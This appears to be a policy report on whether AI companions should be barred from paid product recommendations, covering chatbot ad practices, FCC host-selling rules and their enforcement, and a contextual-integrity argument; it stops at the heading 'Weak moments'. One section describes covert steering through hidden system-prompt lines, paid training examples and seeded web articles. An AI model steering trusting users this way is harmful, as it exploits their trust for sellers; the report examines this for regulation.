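# Should AI companions be barred from recommending products to the users who trust them?

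## How products get into conversations with AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot with a lasting persona, built for a continuing personal relationship with its user. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. The user picks or designs a character and comes back to it over weeks or years, and the software stores what the user has told it and brings it up later. A general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a chatbot built for tasks and questions. The operator of either kind of chatbot is the company that offers it to users.

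AI companions are expensive to run and most users pay nothing, so operators have a reason to sell other companies access to the conversation. Whether the law should stop companions from recommending products depends largely on how paid promotion would enter the conversation. Some forms are visible on the screen, while others leave no trace in the text.

### Companions, assistants and the people who use them

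California and New York have both defined AI companions in law, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining companion chatbot*. California's Senate Bill 243 covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across many interactions. New York's law covers a system that keeps information from earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and carries on a dialogue about personal matters. Both laws exclude customer service bots and systems marketed for efficiency or technical help. Rijo concludes that a product's function, not its marketing label, decides whether it is covered, but exempting systems based on how they are marketed seems to make the label matter too.

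ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, answers in a friendly voice and is available at any hour, so people can have something like a companion without downloading a companion app. The Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises Virginia's legislature, concluded in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that policy cannot meaningfully separate "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying language model and from design features that both share. JCOTS was considering emotional harms, such as dependence and self-harm. The distinction may matter more for selling, where a suggestion from a persona that has spent a year as someone's girlfriend could carry more weight than one from a tool he opened to fix a spreadsheet.

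A 2026 Pew Research Center survey, cited by JCOTS, found that about half of American adults use chatbots, a quarter use them almost daily, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support. Among teenagers, Pew found in 2025 that 64% used chatbots and 28% did so almost daily. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, found in a 2025 survey that about a third of teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction or relationships. These figures vary with the question and the country. The UK's AI Security Institute found that around a third of its respondents had turned to a chatbot for emotional support in the past year, more than twice the share Pew found among American adults.

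Fourteen percent of American adults is more than 35 million people. Character.AI had over 20 million monthly users in spring 2026, according to Rijo. These figures measure different things, but they make it likely that a large share of the company people get from chatbots comes from general assistants. A rule that covered only products sold as companions would miss people who use general assistants for company. Dedicated apps also matter because minors can use many of them. Deepsee.io, a firm that checks the quality of advertising space, examined 4,346 companion apps and found that 2,589 of them (60%) had app store ratings that allow this.

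### Advice, paid advice and advertisements

A man who lives alone might talk to an AI companion most evenings and mention one night that he has been sleeping badly for weeks.

The companion might suggest blackout curtains because its training material connects dark rooms with better sleep. If no money lies behind the suggestion, it is an unpaid recommendation. A paid recommendation is advice to buy or use something that has been influenced by money passing between the seller and the operator. The suggestion would be paid if a curtain company paid the operator and the payment affected whether the companion mentioned the curtains, or how warmly, even though its words could be exactly the same. A separate advertisement would appear in a labelled box from the curtain company beside or below the chatbot's reply.

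The man can pick out the box, but he can't tell the first two apart by reading them. Much of the argument over bans and labels is about this problem.

Commissions don't fit neatly into one category. An operator may earn a commission when a user buys through a link, whether or not the commission affects which link appears. In *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, Snyder, writing as privacy counsel for the NAI, an advertising industry group, notes that these affiliate deals are harder to see than ordinary advertisements. Snyder argues that an undisclosed deal that shapes the advice is worse than an unlabelled ad because it distorts the guidance the user came for.

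### The routes money can take

**An advertisement below the answer.** The man sees a labelled advertisement for a mattress below the companion's reply about his sleep. OpenAI introduced this format in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) and promised that advertisements would not influence the answers above them. ChatGPT should not show him the mattress, because OpenAI bars advertisements near health and mental health topics. Its advertising policy, as Snyder quotes it, also rules out "emotionally reliant contexts". Snyder complains that the policy depends heavily on terms like this one without defining them clearly. A lonely man's remark about sleep, for example, could be taken as a health problem, a sign of emotional reliance, or small talk.

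Some advertisements also let users chat with an agent. In September 2026 OpenAI began to test Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advertisement can open a labelled conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that this conversation is separate from the original one, and that the user can explain what matters to him and ask follow-up questions. The man might therefore describe his bad nights again, this time to a mattress company's agent. The advertising firm Smartly runs a similar format on Meta's platforms, where clicking an advertisement opens a chat with a shopping agent. *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future*, from EMARKETER, reports Smartly's claim that the format's sales are five times those of Meta's basic advertisements. That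 figure comes from the company selling the format, but it suggests why the industry is interested.

**The chatbot lists a sponsored item first.** The man asks which white-noise machine to buy and gets a list of five, with the sponsor's at the top. All five may be decent machines and everything the chatbot says about them may be true, but the order promotes the sponsor's. Search engines have sold the top of the page for decades, with a label on the paid result, but a list inside a chatbot's reply reads as the chatbot's own ranking. If payment set the order, the list is a paid recommendation. It is also steering, which means moving users toward a sponsored product by the choice, order or wording of what the chatbot says.

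**Instructions in the system prompt.** Operators usually give the model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user types anything. In a companion, these set the character's name, manner and limits. Another line could tell it to bring up a certain herbal tea whenever the user complains of tiredness. The companion might then tell a tired user that it had been worrying about him and ask if he had tried the tea. This method is cheap, and an operator can add the line in the morning and delete it in the afternoon. However, it leaves a written instruction on the operator's systems, which an investigator could in principle ask for.

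Developers shape a model's behaviour by training it on example conversations and rewarding the answers they prefer. A company that sells a sleep supplement could pay a developer to include examples in which the supplement finally helps someone sleep. The model would then tend to suggest the supplement without being instructed to, in the same voice it uses for everything else, and nothing in the user's conversation would reveal the deal.

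A milder version targets the text that models read. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the IPA, a British advertising trade body, describes a shift in marketing from influencing people to influencing AI agents, which research and compare products and sometimes buy them for the user. A supplement maker could pay a website for a flattering article in the hope that chatbots will draw on it. If the companion then repeats the article's praise but leaves out the word "sponsored", the man has no hint that anyone paid. Because the seller pays the publisher and the operator gets nothing, the companion's advice is not strictly a paid recommendation, though the difference would hardly matter to the man. A law that covers only payments from sellers to operators would not apply.

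Companions can also sell their operator's own products, with no outside seller involved. A companion might tell a user that it wishes it could stay on a voice call until he falls asleep, and that voice calls come with the premium plan. Or the app might invite him to buy it a virtual present. This is the established business model for companions, and it gives the persona its most direct leverage, because the user is buying more of the companion. Replika's companions, for example, sent users blurred selfies that could be revealed only with a subscription. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) recounts a BBC report about a married man whose in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend had reached $10,000 by the time his wife found out. One case can't establish what users typically spend, but it does show that a rule against third-party payments would leave some of the largest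 sums untouched.

In this version, the advertisements appear somewhere else. The companion gives the man sensible advice and mentions no product, but the next morning his social media feed is full of mattress advertisements. Someone reading the conversation would find nothing wrong with it. Snyder distinguishes matching an advertisement to the topic under discussion, which websites have long done, from using what someone wrote to build a lasting profile that follows them from one service to another. The second is more serious when the person was confiding in a companion.

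### Who does what, as of December 2026

OpenAI has publicly gone furthest in bringing advertisements into conversations. It announced its plans on 16 January 2026 and began testing on 9 February with logged-in American adults on the free tier and on Go, its $8-a-month plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system chooses advertisements by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past interactions with advertisements. Users can turn off personalisation, and those on the free tier can turn off advertisements altogether if they accept fewer free messages a day. The more expensive plans have no advertisements. OpenAI also shows none to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18.

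Advertising in ChatGPT grew quickly. By 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, the advertising service covered 89 countries, and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. In the August post, OpenAI also promises to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. It doesn't explain the phrase, but the advertising trade usually uses "native" for advertisements that take on the form of whatever surrounds them. All of OpenAI's formats so far stay outside the answer.

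AdExchanger's *At its first ever Cannes* reports that an OpenAI executive put the share of questions with direct commercial intent at around 20%. The executive said a wider set has commercial potential, and gave the example of someone who asks about the best season for a family trip to the Alps, who isn't shopping yet but may be soon. The same is true of the man who can't sleep, but OpenAI's health exclusion keeps ads out of that conversation.

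That exclusion applies to conversations, though, so some companies that sell wellbeing can still advertise. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the advertisers whose results OpenAI has promoted include WeightWatchers and the wellness brand Dose. A measurement firm found that 67% of Dose's extra purchases came from new customers. Such brands can evidently find buyers in ChatGPT, presumably in conversations about other topics.

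Google has tested advertisements in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of its search engine, and now appears to be preparing them for the Gemini app. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, reported on 5 December that a Google DeepMind job listing revealed a plan for advertisements based on users' conversations. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, adds that the job is for an engineering director and that the listing describes using context from several messages to find a relevant advertisement. Google could still drop the plan. The audience would be very large, since the app passed a billion users in October, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

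Meta's approach leaves the conversation itself unchanged. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its platforms. For example, a chat about hiking might lead to advertisements for boots. Meta initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics and several other sensitive subjects to target advertisements. If a man tells the AI that he sleeps badly, that ought to count as health. If he says that he eats alone most nights, it is much less clear that any exclusion applies. Meta has also offered chatbots with the faces of celebrities such as Snoop Dogg and Paris Hilton, so some of these conversations are closer to companionship than to search.

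Snapchat's My AI, which Figueroa describes as a constant, non-judgmental companion, appears in the user's contact list alongside real friends. Snap began testing sponsored links in My AI's conversations in 2023, and has told users on its help pages that what they write to My AI may affect the ads they see. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, xAI's chatbot, which includes companion characters. If carried out as described, this plan would go further than OpenAI's by putting paid recommendations inside the answer itself.

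In February 2026, Anthropic promised that Claude would carry no advertisements or sponsored links and that advertisers would not influence its answers. The company also said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision, so the policy could change. Perplexity, the AI search engine company, had sold sponsored follow-up questions since late 2024 and was reportedly phasing them out that same month.

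Figueroa wrote in spring 2026 that apps built as companions had not yet fully adopted advertising inside conversation. That is probably still true, but the pressure to advertise is strong because few users pay. Character.AI gives its basic service away and charges $9.99 a month for the premium version, and fewer than 5% of companion app users subscribe, according to research by Deepsee.io that Rijo cites. Rijo calls the resulting pressure structural. A small companion app can also now add advertising without hiring a sales team. Kontext raised $10 million in 2025 to place advertisements inside AI conversations, and the advertising exchange PubMatic began sending it automated demand that December. In June 2026 Taboola, which places advertisements across the web, opened its own system to outside chatbot developers.

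However, the research firm EMARKETER expects more than 80% of American spending on AI advertising in 2026 to go to ads placed next to AI content, and the rest to ads inside chat interfaces. Settling the point would require a count of the companion apps that carry advertising in the chat itself, which none of these figures includes.

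## The television rules on host-selling and program-length commercials, and how they were enforced

Many American children's programmes once had a host who also advertised products. On *Romper Room*, a nursery-school programme that began in the 1950s, a teacher led the children watching at home through songs and games and promoted the programme's own toys. A four-year-old had little reason to treat the promotions differently from the songs.

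The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, has had a policy against host-selling since 1974. Host-selling is the use of a program's host or characters to sell products to the children watching it. The policy is probably the nearest precedent for barring AI companions from recommending products to users who trust them. A second FCC rule deals with program-length commercials. People often confuse the two rules, partly because a single commercial can break both.

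### From the Hot Wheels cartoon to the 1990 Act

In September 1969 ABC began showing *Hot Wheels*, a Saturday-morning cartoon about young racing drivers that shared its name with a line of Mattel toy cars. Topper, a rival toy maker, complained to the FCC that the cartoon amounted to a half-hour advertisement. The FCC largely agreed. It found that Mattel was getting promotion beyond the commercials stations had logged, and it required stations to count part of the programme as advertising. ABC dropped the series in 1971.

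A broader challenge came in 1970, when Action for Children's Television (ACT), a campaign group founded by mothers in Massachusetts two years earlier, asked the FCC to ban all commercials from children's programmes and to forbid performers on them to mention any brand. Before the FCC acted, the broadcasters' trade body, the National Association of Broadcasters, tightened its voluntary code. From January 1973 the code barred children's hosts and leading cartoon characters from delivering commercials in or next to their own shows. Later amendments cut the time for advertising and other interruptions to 9.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays.

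In its *Children's Television Report and Policy Statement* of 1974, the FCC rejected the ban ACT wanted, reasoning that commercials paid for the programmes. It adopted the policy against host-selling and told stations to separate programmes clearly from commercials, which is why announcers used to tell children that the show would be back "after these messages". A federal appeals court upheld the FCC's approach in 1977. For limits on advertising time, the FCC relied on the broadcasters' code. The broadcasters' association abandoned the whole code in the early 1980s, after the Justice Department brought an antitrust case against parts of it that had nothing to do with children.

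The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, tried to go further than the FCC. In 1978 its staff proposed a ban on television advertising aimed at children too young to understand what advertising is for. Broadcasters, toy makers and food companies fought the proposal, and in 1980 Congress barred the FTC from basing such a rule on a finding that advertising to children is unfair. The bar remains law, but the FTC can still act against advertising that deceives children.

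In 1984 the FCC, under a chairman who preferred to leave such matters to the market, abolished its guidelines on advertising time and its policy against program-length commercials, for both children's and adults' programmes. It kept the policy against host-selling. Toy companies were already moving into cartoons. *He-Man and the Masters of the Universe*, built around Mattel's action figures, had started in 1983, and *The Transformers*, *My Little Pony* and many others followed. The host-selling policy stopped He-Man from recommending his toy castle in commercials during his own programme, but it didn't stop the programme from showing him defending the castle for twenty minutes.

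In 1987 the appeals court held that the FCC had not justified dropping the limits for children. In 1988 Congress passed a bill to restore them, but President Reagan vetoed it. Two years later a similar bill, the Children's Television Act, became law without President Bush's signature.

### What each rule says

The Act limits advertising in children's programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 minutes an hour on weekdays. The FCC applies the limits to programmes made for children aged 12 and under. Its rules were due to take effect in October 1991, but the agency gave broadcasters and cable operators until January 1992 to prepare.

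Under the program-length rule, the full running time of a program-length commercial counts as advertising toward these limits. *In the Matter of Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation* (2022), an FCC notice proposing fines in a later Hot Wheels case, gives the definition that the FCC adopted in 1991: "a program associated with a product, in which commercials for that product are aired". Suppose a station shows a half-hour cartoon about a toy robot on a Saturday morning, with one 30-second commercial for the robot in the middle. The station has broadcast 30 minutes of advertising in an hour when the limit is 10.5 minutes, even if it ran no other commercials.

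The FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children's Television; Cable Operators* (2006) states that programme characters and hosts may not sell products in commercials during or adjacent to shows in which they appear. This ban on host-selling covers any product and does not depend on the amount of advertising time, so one short commercial is enough to violate it.

The FCC gives a different reason for each rule. It restricts program-length commercials because young children have trouble telling programmes from commercials, and a toy commercial inside a cartoon about the same toy makes this harder. It restricts host-selling because children trust the character, and the FCC argued that this trust lets advertisers "take unfair advantage of the relationship". An adult who recognises an advertisement might still trust a companion, so the second reason could extend to adults if attachment does make people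 easier to sell to. The FCC has never extended it that far, and hosts of talk shows for adults may read out commercials on their own programmes.

Five commercials show where the two rules overlap and where they don't:

| Commercial | Host-selling? | Program-length commercial? |
|---|---|---|
| A toy garage, during a cartoon about the same brand of cars, with no character from the cartoon in the commercial | No | Yes |
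| Ordinary toothpaste, which a cartoon's hero recommends during the hero's own show | Yes | No |
| Cereal with free figurines of a cartoon's characters, who appear in the commercial, during their show | Yes | Yes |
| The toy garage, during an unrelated cartoon | No | No |
| The toothpaste, which the same hero recommends during an unrelated cartoon | No | No |

The last two rows describe ordinary business. A station can advertise He-Man toys to children who like He-Man during the second cartoon after the show. The toy-based cartoon is also legal. A toy company may design the characters, help pay for the series and release a new figure on the day it first appears on screen. Neither rule applies as long as the commercials run elsewhere.

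ACT's complaint in the 1980s had been about the cartoons themselves, and the FCC could have adopted a broader definition that covered programmes conceived as vehicles for toys. Instead it chose one that it described as "clear, easy to understand and apply, and narrowly tailored", and the definition was at least clear and easy to apply.

The description survives in FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order and Forfeiture Order* (2000), where a station owner quoted it back at the agency.

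Officials can apply either rule without finding out who paid for the cartoon or what the toy maker hoped to gain from it. They can settle most cases with a recording of the broadcast and the name of the product, which makes both rules much easier to enforce than any rule about paid advice from a chatbot.

### The extension to websites

By 2004 some stations were running web addresses across the bottom of the screen during children's programmes. The FCC decided that showing the address of a site that sells toys was much like telling children to go to the shop. It therefore allowed an address to appear during programme material only if the website met four conditions:

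1. The site offers a substantial amount of genuine content that is related to the programme or otherwise noncommercial.
2. The site is not primarily intended for commercial purposes, including advertising and online sales.
3. The home page and other menu pages are clearly labelled to distinguish the noncommercial sections from the commercial ones.
4. The page at the displayed address is not itself used for sales or advertising, and has no link labelled "store" or link to another page with commercial material.

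The 2004 order also extended the host-selling rule to websites. Stations could not show the address of any site that used a programme's characters to sell, even if the address appeared in a commercial. Broadcasters objected that characters often just decorate a page or guide children around it. They also pointed out that the four conditions let a site sell programme merchandise in a labelled shop, but the host-selling rule seemed to ban anything with a character on it.

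Industry representatives and children's advocates negotiated a narrower version, which the FCC adopted in 2006 and which took effect in January 2007. It applies only to web pages devoted mainly to free, noncommercial content about the programme or one of its characters. A station may not show the web address during or next to the programme if, at that time, those pages sell products featuring a character from the programme or use such a character to actively sell products. The rule exempts outside companies' sites that the broadcaster's pages link to, those companies' on-air advertisements for their own sites, and pages devoted mainly to many characters from many programmes.

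Under this version, a cartoon character can sell lunchboxes in the shop section of the programme's site. The FCC thought the shop was far enough from the programme to weaken the effect. It offered no measurements to support this, and a shop one click away from a favourite character doesn't seem very far. But the compromise gave broadcasters a rule they could follow.

Some petitioners also argued that a web address is not a commercial and that the FCC was overstepping its authority by making the rule. The FCC answered that it was regulating television advertising, not internet content. On free speech, it relied on the weaker constitutional protection that American courts give commercial speech. A restriction on such speech can stand if it directly advances a substantial government interest and goes no further than necessary. The FCC argued that its rule met this test because it limited only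 when certain web addresses could appear on television and did not restrict the websites themselves.

### Fines for a few seconds

KXVO, a station in Omaha, Nebraska, had been on the air for less than a year when it showed a 30-second commercial for Golden Crisp cereal during *That's Warner Bros.* on 6 October 1995. Five seconds of it offered a free figurine of one of six characters from the programme, including Bugs Bunny and Daffy Duck.

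The station's owner, Gary Cocola, argued that the product was cereal and the characters merely appeared in the commercial. He said this was at most host-selling, and that the proper penalty was an admonishment, a formal reprimand with no fine. The FCC ruled that the figurines were products too, and that showing them for five seconds made the whole program a program-length commercial. It fined Cocola $7,500 for this and two other program-length commercials, and admonished him for the host-selling.

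So KXVO paid nothing for the part of the breach that most resembles a companion's sales pitch. This is one case, but the difference in penalties follows from how the rules work. A program-length commercial automatically breaks the time limits, which carry fines, while a cartoon hero can recommend toothpaste and stay well within them.

How long a product is on screen does not affect whether a programme counts as a program-length commercial. In one case that the FCC cited, a fast-food commercial offered a trip to Disney World as a prize and briefly showed Goofy during *Goof Troop*. In another, from 2008, a commercial for Nintendo's Game Boy ran during a Pokémon programme. According to the FCC, half of the letter M and the letters ON from the word "Pokémon" were visible for slightly more than one second. That was enough to make the programme a program-length commercial. Such a brief appearance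 probably didn't confuse many children, but a rule without a minimum spares officials from arguing over how many seconds are too many, and advertisers can comply by keeping the related product out altogether.

Cocola also objected to the size of the fine. Another station had paid $15,000 for 59 breaches of the advertising limits, or about $254 each, while his three cost $2,500 each. The FCC replied that it sets a fine based on the number of breaches, how long each lasted, the period they covered, whether the station had an effective compliance programme, and the station's explanation. It also said that program-length commercials are far more serious than slightly exceeding the time limits. Three other stations had each paid the same $7,500 for three program-length commercials.

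The FCC issued its final order in May 2000, more than four and a half years after the cereal commercial. KXVO came up again in the next big case.

### Hot Wheels again

Between 10 November and 16 December 2018, more than 100 stations ran a commercial for the Hot Wheels Super Ultimate Garage during *Team Hot Wheels*. Almost all of them ran it eleven times, across eight half-hour episodes. Sinclair Broadcast Group, one of the largest owners of American television stations, distributed both the programme and the commercial.

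The breach appears to have been a clerical mistake. Sinclair had noted that the commercial should not run with Hot Wheels programmes. But after the company changed how it handled such restrictions, the note never reached the traffic department, which schedules commercials, according to Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024).

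In September 2022 the FCC proposed fines totaling $3,374,000 against 21 broadcasters. Sinclair faced $2,652,000, or $32,000 for nearly every station. Nexstar, another large owner, faced $26,000 for each of its seven stations, and the rest mostly faced $20,000 a station. The FCC justified Sinclair's higher rate by the company's size and record. In the previous 17 years the agency had sanctioned Sinclair stations eleven times for program-length commercials, with six admonishments and five fines. It complained that this time no employee had noticed the problem in over a month.

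Smaller owners had records as well. The stations included KXVO, by then under a different licensee; KFXA in Iowa, which had been fined $7,500 for three program-length commercials in 1998; and KMTW in Kansas, whose owner had faced a $16,000 fine for six in 2010. These cases suggest that a station's checks can lapse in the years after a fine. They don't prove that fines fail to deter, because the breaches were so many years apart and Sinclair supplied the 2018 programmes.

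Two years later, the FCC's final order, *In the Matter of Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation, et al* (2024), confirmed $3,334,000 in fines against 19 station groups. The commissioners split 3-2 along party lines, the law firm Wiley reported in *Children's Programming Commercial Limits Violations Result in $3M Fine for Broadcasters*.

Brendan Carr, one of the two dissenting Republicans, had voted for the 2022 notice but objected to the order's "stacked penalties" and "creative math" because it treated each airing of the commercial as a separate violation, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Settles $2.6 Million Forfeiture Against Sinclair for $500,000* (2025). TV Technology's *FCC Orders $3.3M in Fines Against 113 TV Stations* reports that he also stressed that showing a programme based on a line of toys is not itself a violation.

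Carr was partly right about the arithmetic. In its 2022 notice, the FCC said it was not multiplying a base fine by the number of breaches, and it counted the eight episodes, not the eleven airings. But the amounts rose with the number of episodes. A Sinclair station that showed seven affected episodes faced $28,000 instead of $32,000, and two stations that carried the episodes on two channels faced double the usual $20,000. However, Sinclair's $4,000 an episode was half the standard base fine of $8,000 for a violation, and the legal maximum was $55,052.

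Nathan Simington, the other dissenter, objected on more basic grounds. In June 2024 the Supreme Court had held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud without a jury trial. Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024) reports that Simington promised to vote against every FCC fine until the agency had worked out how the ruling affected its own powers.

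The broadcasters asked the FCC to cancel the fines. Carr had become the FCC's chairman by the following summer, and Sinclair settled on 27 June 2025. Under the consent decree in the FCC's *Sinclair Broadcast Group, LLC, Applications for Renewal of License and Pending Matters* (2025), the company agreed to a "voluntary contribution" of $500,000 and a compliance plan. Sinclair admitted the facts but not liability. The FCC's staff did not find that it had broken the law, and they agreed not to use those facts when setting future penalties for Sinclair unless new evidence emerged.

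Sinclair's $500,000 settlement comes to about $6,000 for each of the 83 Sinclair stations in the 2022 notice. It also settled several unrelated matters, including 63 days of missing captions at a station in Rochester, New York. A Baltimore station with a different owner had shown the same commercials in the same episodes and paid a $20,000 fine, which the FCC proposed in 2020. Sinclair, the company with the longest record, paid less than a third as much per station. The settlement equalled about 43 minutes of Sinclair's 2021 revenue, which was $6.1 billion.

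Eight more owners settled in July 2025, according to TV Technology's *FCC Settles Kidvid Cases With More Broadcasters*, and the FCC reached a consent decree with Cunningham Broadcasting in August. By then, children who had watched the commercials at age six were about thirteen, too old for the rule to cover.

### How the breaches came to light

Stations report their own compliance. They must regularly place a certificate in a public online file showing whether they kept to the advertising limits. When renewing a licence, they must also certify that they complied with the limits and with the policies on host-selling and program-length commercials, or explain why they did not. The 1990 Act requires the FCC to consider this record before renewing a licence.

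Stations have a reason to be honest, since a false or incomplete application can bring a further penalty, but they have little reason to expect leniency in return. When Cocola asked for a lower fine because he had disclosed KXVO's breaches voluntarily, the FCC pointed out that the form had required him to disclose them.

The Hot Wheels case shows that the system could produce evidence of a breach quickly, but nobody at the FCC seems to have been looking for it. Some stations disclosed the commercials in their public files in January 2019, about six weeks after the last one ran. The FCC took up the matter only after stations began to file renewal applications in June 2020, and Sinclair gave FCC staff a full account that November. Nine stations that had admitted the breach in their public files later left it out of their renewal applications, according to the FCC's notes on each station.

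Most of the breaches in these cases look like accidents. Stations have an obvious motive to call them accidents, but they gain little by it because the FCC doesn't accept inadvertence as an excuse. It is also hard to see why a company would risk a fine and trouble with its licence to run a toy commercial during the wrong cartoon when it could legally run it during the next one. But the record relies on stations reporting their own breaches, so we can't tell from it how many went unnoticed or unreported. A station that lied would risk being caught, though, because anyone can record a broadcast.

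Licensees blamed their suppliers, as Cocola did with the WB network and advertisers. In the Hot Wheels case, a Nexstar station in Chicago said it could not insert commercials into the network's programmes because the network controlled all the commercial time. The FCC rejected these arguments, as it had since at least 1967. A licensee is responsible for what its station broadcasts. A contract may let the station recover the fine from its supplier, but that is a private matter between the two companies.

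Holding stations strictly responsible is better than letting the station, the network and the advertiser blame one another, though it can seem harsh on a station that had no control over the commercial. It also gives stations a reason to demand better checks from their suppliers. The FCC took the same approach to websites in 2006, when it refused to let broadcasters rely on a programme supplier's assurance that an address met the four conditions.

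### Whether the FCC can still impose fines

The Supreme Court took up Simington's question after the FCC fined AT&T, Verizon and other mobile phone companies in 2024 for failing to protect customers' location data. The companies argued that they had a right to a jury, but on 4 June 2026 the court ruled 8-1 for the FCC.

The FCC won, but the reasoning behind the decision limits the force of its fines. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the fines are constitutional because they don't bind anyone. A company that receives one can pay and appeal, or do nothing. If it does nothing, the Justice Department has five years to sue and must prove the case from scratch to a jury that need not defer to the FCC's findings. Until the government wins, the company owes no money or interest, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings.

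Much of this was already in the statute, but companies had often treated the fines as compulsory. The Congressional Research Service expects that more of them may now refuse to pay, although a trial costs money and a dispute with a regulator can damage a company's reputation. It adds that the Justice Department might decline to pursue some cases. A $20,000 fine for a toy commercial seems likely to be one of them, since a federal jury trial could easily cost both sides more than that.

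The FCC can also put pressure on broadcasters through licence renewal. Sinclair's settlement included the renewal of its pending licences, which were presumably worth far more to the company than $500,000. It is less clear how heavily the agency could weigh a breach at renewal before the fine for it had been tried in court. Most other businesses don't need an FCC licence, so they don't face this pressure.

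### Programmes outside the FCC's reach

When the FCC proposed the Hot Wheels fines, Commissioner Geoffrey Starks compared broadcast television to a trusted local swimming pool and the internet to the ocean. He was right that the limits on advertising in children's programmes don't cover online video, but slightly wrong to call broadcasting the only platform with such limits. In the same notice, the FCC warned that cable operators and satellite providers could also face higher fines.

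The gap matters more each year as children watch less scheduled television. On YouTube, the host of a children's channel can open a toy, play with it and tell viewers how fun it is. *Children's Programming Commercial Limits Violations Result in $3M Fine for Broadcasters*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that host-selling there probably earns the host more money, whereas on broadcast television it would bring a fine. Online hosts must still follow general advertising law, including the FTC's rules against deception, but no equivalent of the FCC's policy stops them from selling to children who trust them if they clearly label the advertising.

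The other rule doesn't cover streaming services either. A service could show children *Team Hot Wheels* with the garage commercial in the middle of every episode without breaking any FCC limit on children's advertising.

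## The case for barring paid recommendations by companions

Supporters of a host-selling rule for AI companions argue that adults come to trust companions much as children trust a television character, and that sellers can make more use of the adults' trust. Unlike the teacher on *Romper Room*, who spoke to every child at once and couldn't hear them, a companion talks to one person at a time and keeps a record of what that person says.

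### What supporters would ban

Most supporters of a ban object to paid promotion that reaches users as part of their relationship with the companion, and few want to stop companions from mentioning products altogether.

Figueroa, a law scholar at Durham University, makes the fullest case but describes the ban in two ways. He first says the law should prohibit undisclosed promotion in emotional or personal exchanges. Later he proposes amending companion laws to ban advertising "embedded within dialogue or attributed to the chatbot's persona". A companion that recommended a herbal tea and disclosed that the tea company was paying would be legal under the first version but not the second. His main argument fits the second better, because he objects to any selling in this setting.

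Under either version, a companion could still suggest blackout curtains to the man who sleeps badly, as long as nobody had paid for the suggestion. He could probably also see a labelled mattress advertisement below the reply.

*Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, proposes a rule that would bar the mattress advertisement. Operators could carry advertisements only if they showed that their product neither responds to therapeutic concerns nor simulates empathy. ChatGPT would almost certainly fail that test, so the rule would apply well beyond companion apps. If this proves politically impossible, Goutbeek would settle for a ban on paid influence inside chatbots' answers.

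In August, the American privacy group EPIC (2026) and fourteen other organisations urged senators to back the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban advertising and paid product promotion to minors through chatbots. The bill covers more kinds of selling than Figueroa's ban, but it would not protect lonely adults.

### Selling in a setting of care

Figueroa builds on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Nissenbaum argues that settings such as medicine, education and friendship each have their own expectations about who may learn what, and what they may do with it. Passing on information violates privacy when it breaks the expectations of the setting in which the person shared it. If a patient shows a doctor a rash, nobody minds if the doctor describes it to a specialist. Describing it to the patient's employer would be a violation, even if the description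 is accurate and the patient showed the rash willingly.

Figueroa applies this to what companions say as well as to what users tell them. Operators market companions as friends who listen, so users expect care and talk as they would to a friend. When a companion speaks warmly or asks about their day, they take it as a sign that the conversation is for their benefit. A paid recommendation uses the same warmth to benefit a seller, and the user doesn't realise that the purpose of the conversation has changed.

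On this view, a paid recommendation is wrong even when the claim is true and the product is good. Suppose the herbal tea helps people relax and costs less than its rivals. The operator has still used the companion's apparent concern for a tired man to sell him something. If he finds out, he has reason to doubt the other kind things the companion has told him, including those nobody paid for. Figueroa seems to mean something like this when he writes that advertising corrupts the medium as well as the messages.

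Figueroa finds the same concern in existing law. A 2010 American statute deals with companies that slip in an offer just after a shopper has paid a different business, when the shopper thinks the buying is over. The comparison is a good one, but the statute allows such offers, and the second company may charge the shopper if it explains its terms and gets express consent. Figueroa also cites the FTC's 1997 case against Joe Camel, the cartoon character who advertised cigarettes. That case was based on the harm that smoking does to children, and few of the products a companion might recommend are as dangerous as cigarettes.

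The argument also depends on users expecting companions not to sell to them. Figueroa supports this mainly with his own earlier work, not with surveys of users. If every companion began to recommend products for money, users might get used to it, as they have with advertisements in search results. But under Nissenbaum's theory, a common practice can still be wrong if it works against the purpose of the setting. People go to companions for company and comfort, and a tea company's money seems to help with these only by keeping the service free.

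### Weak moments

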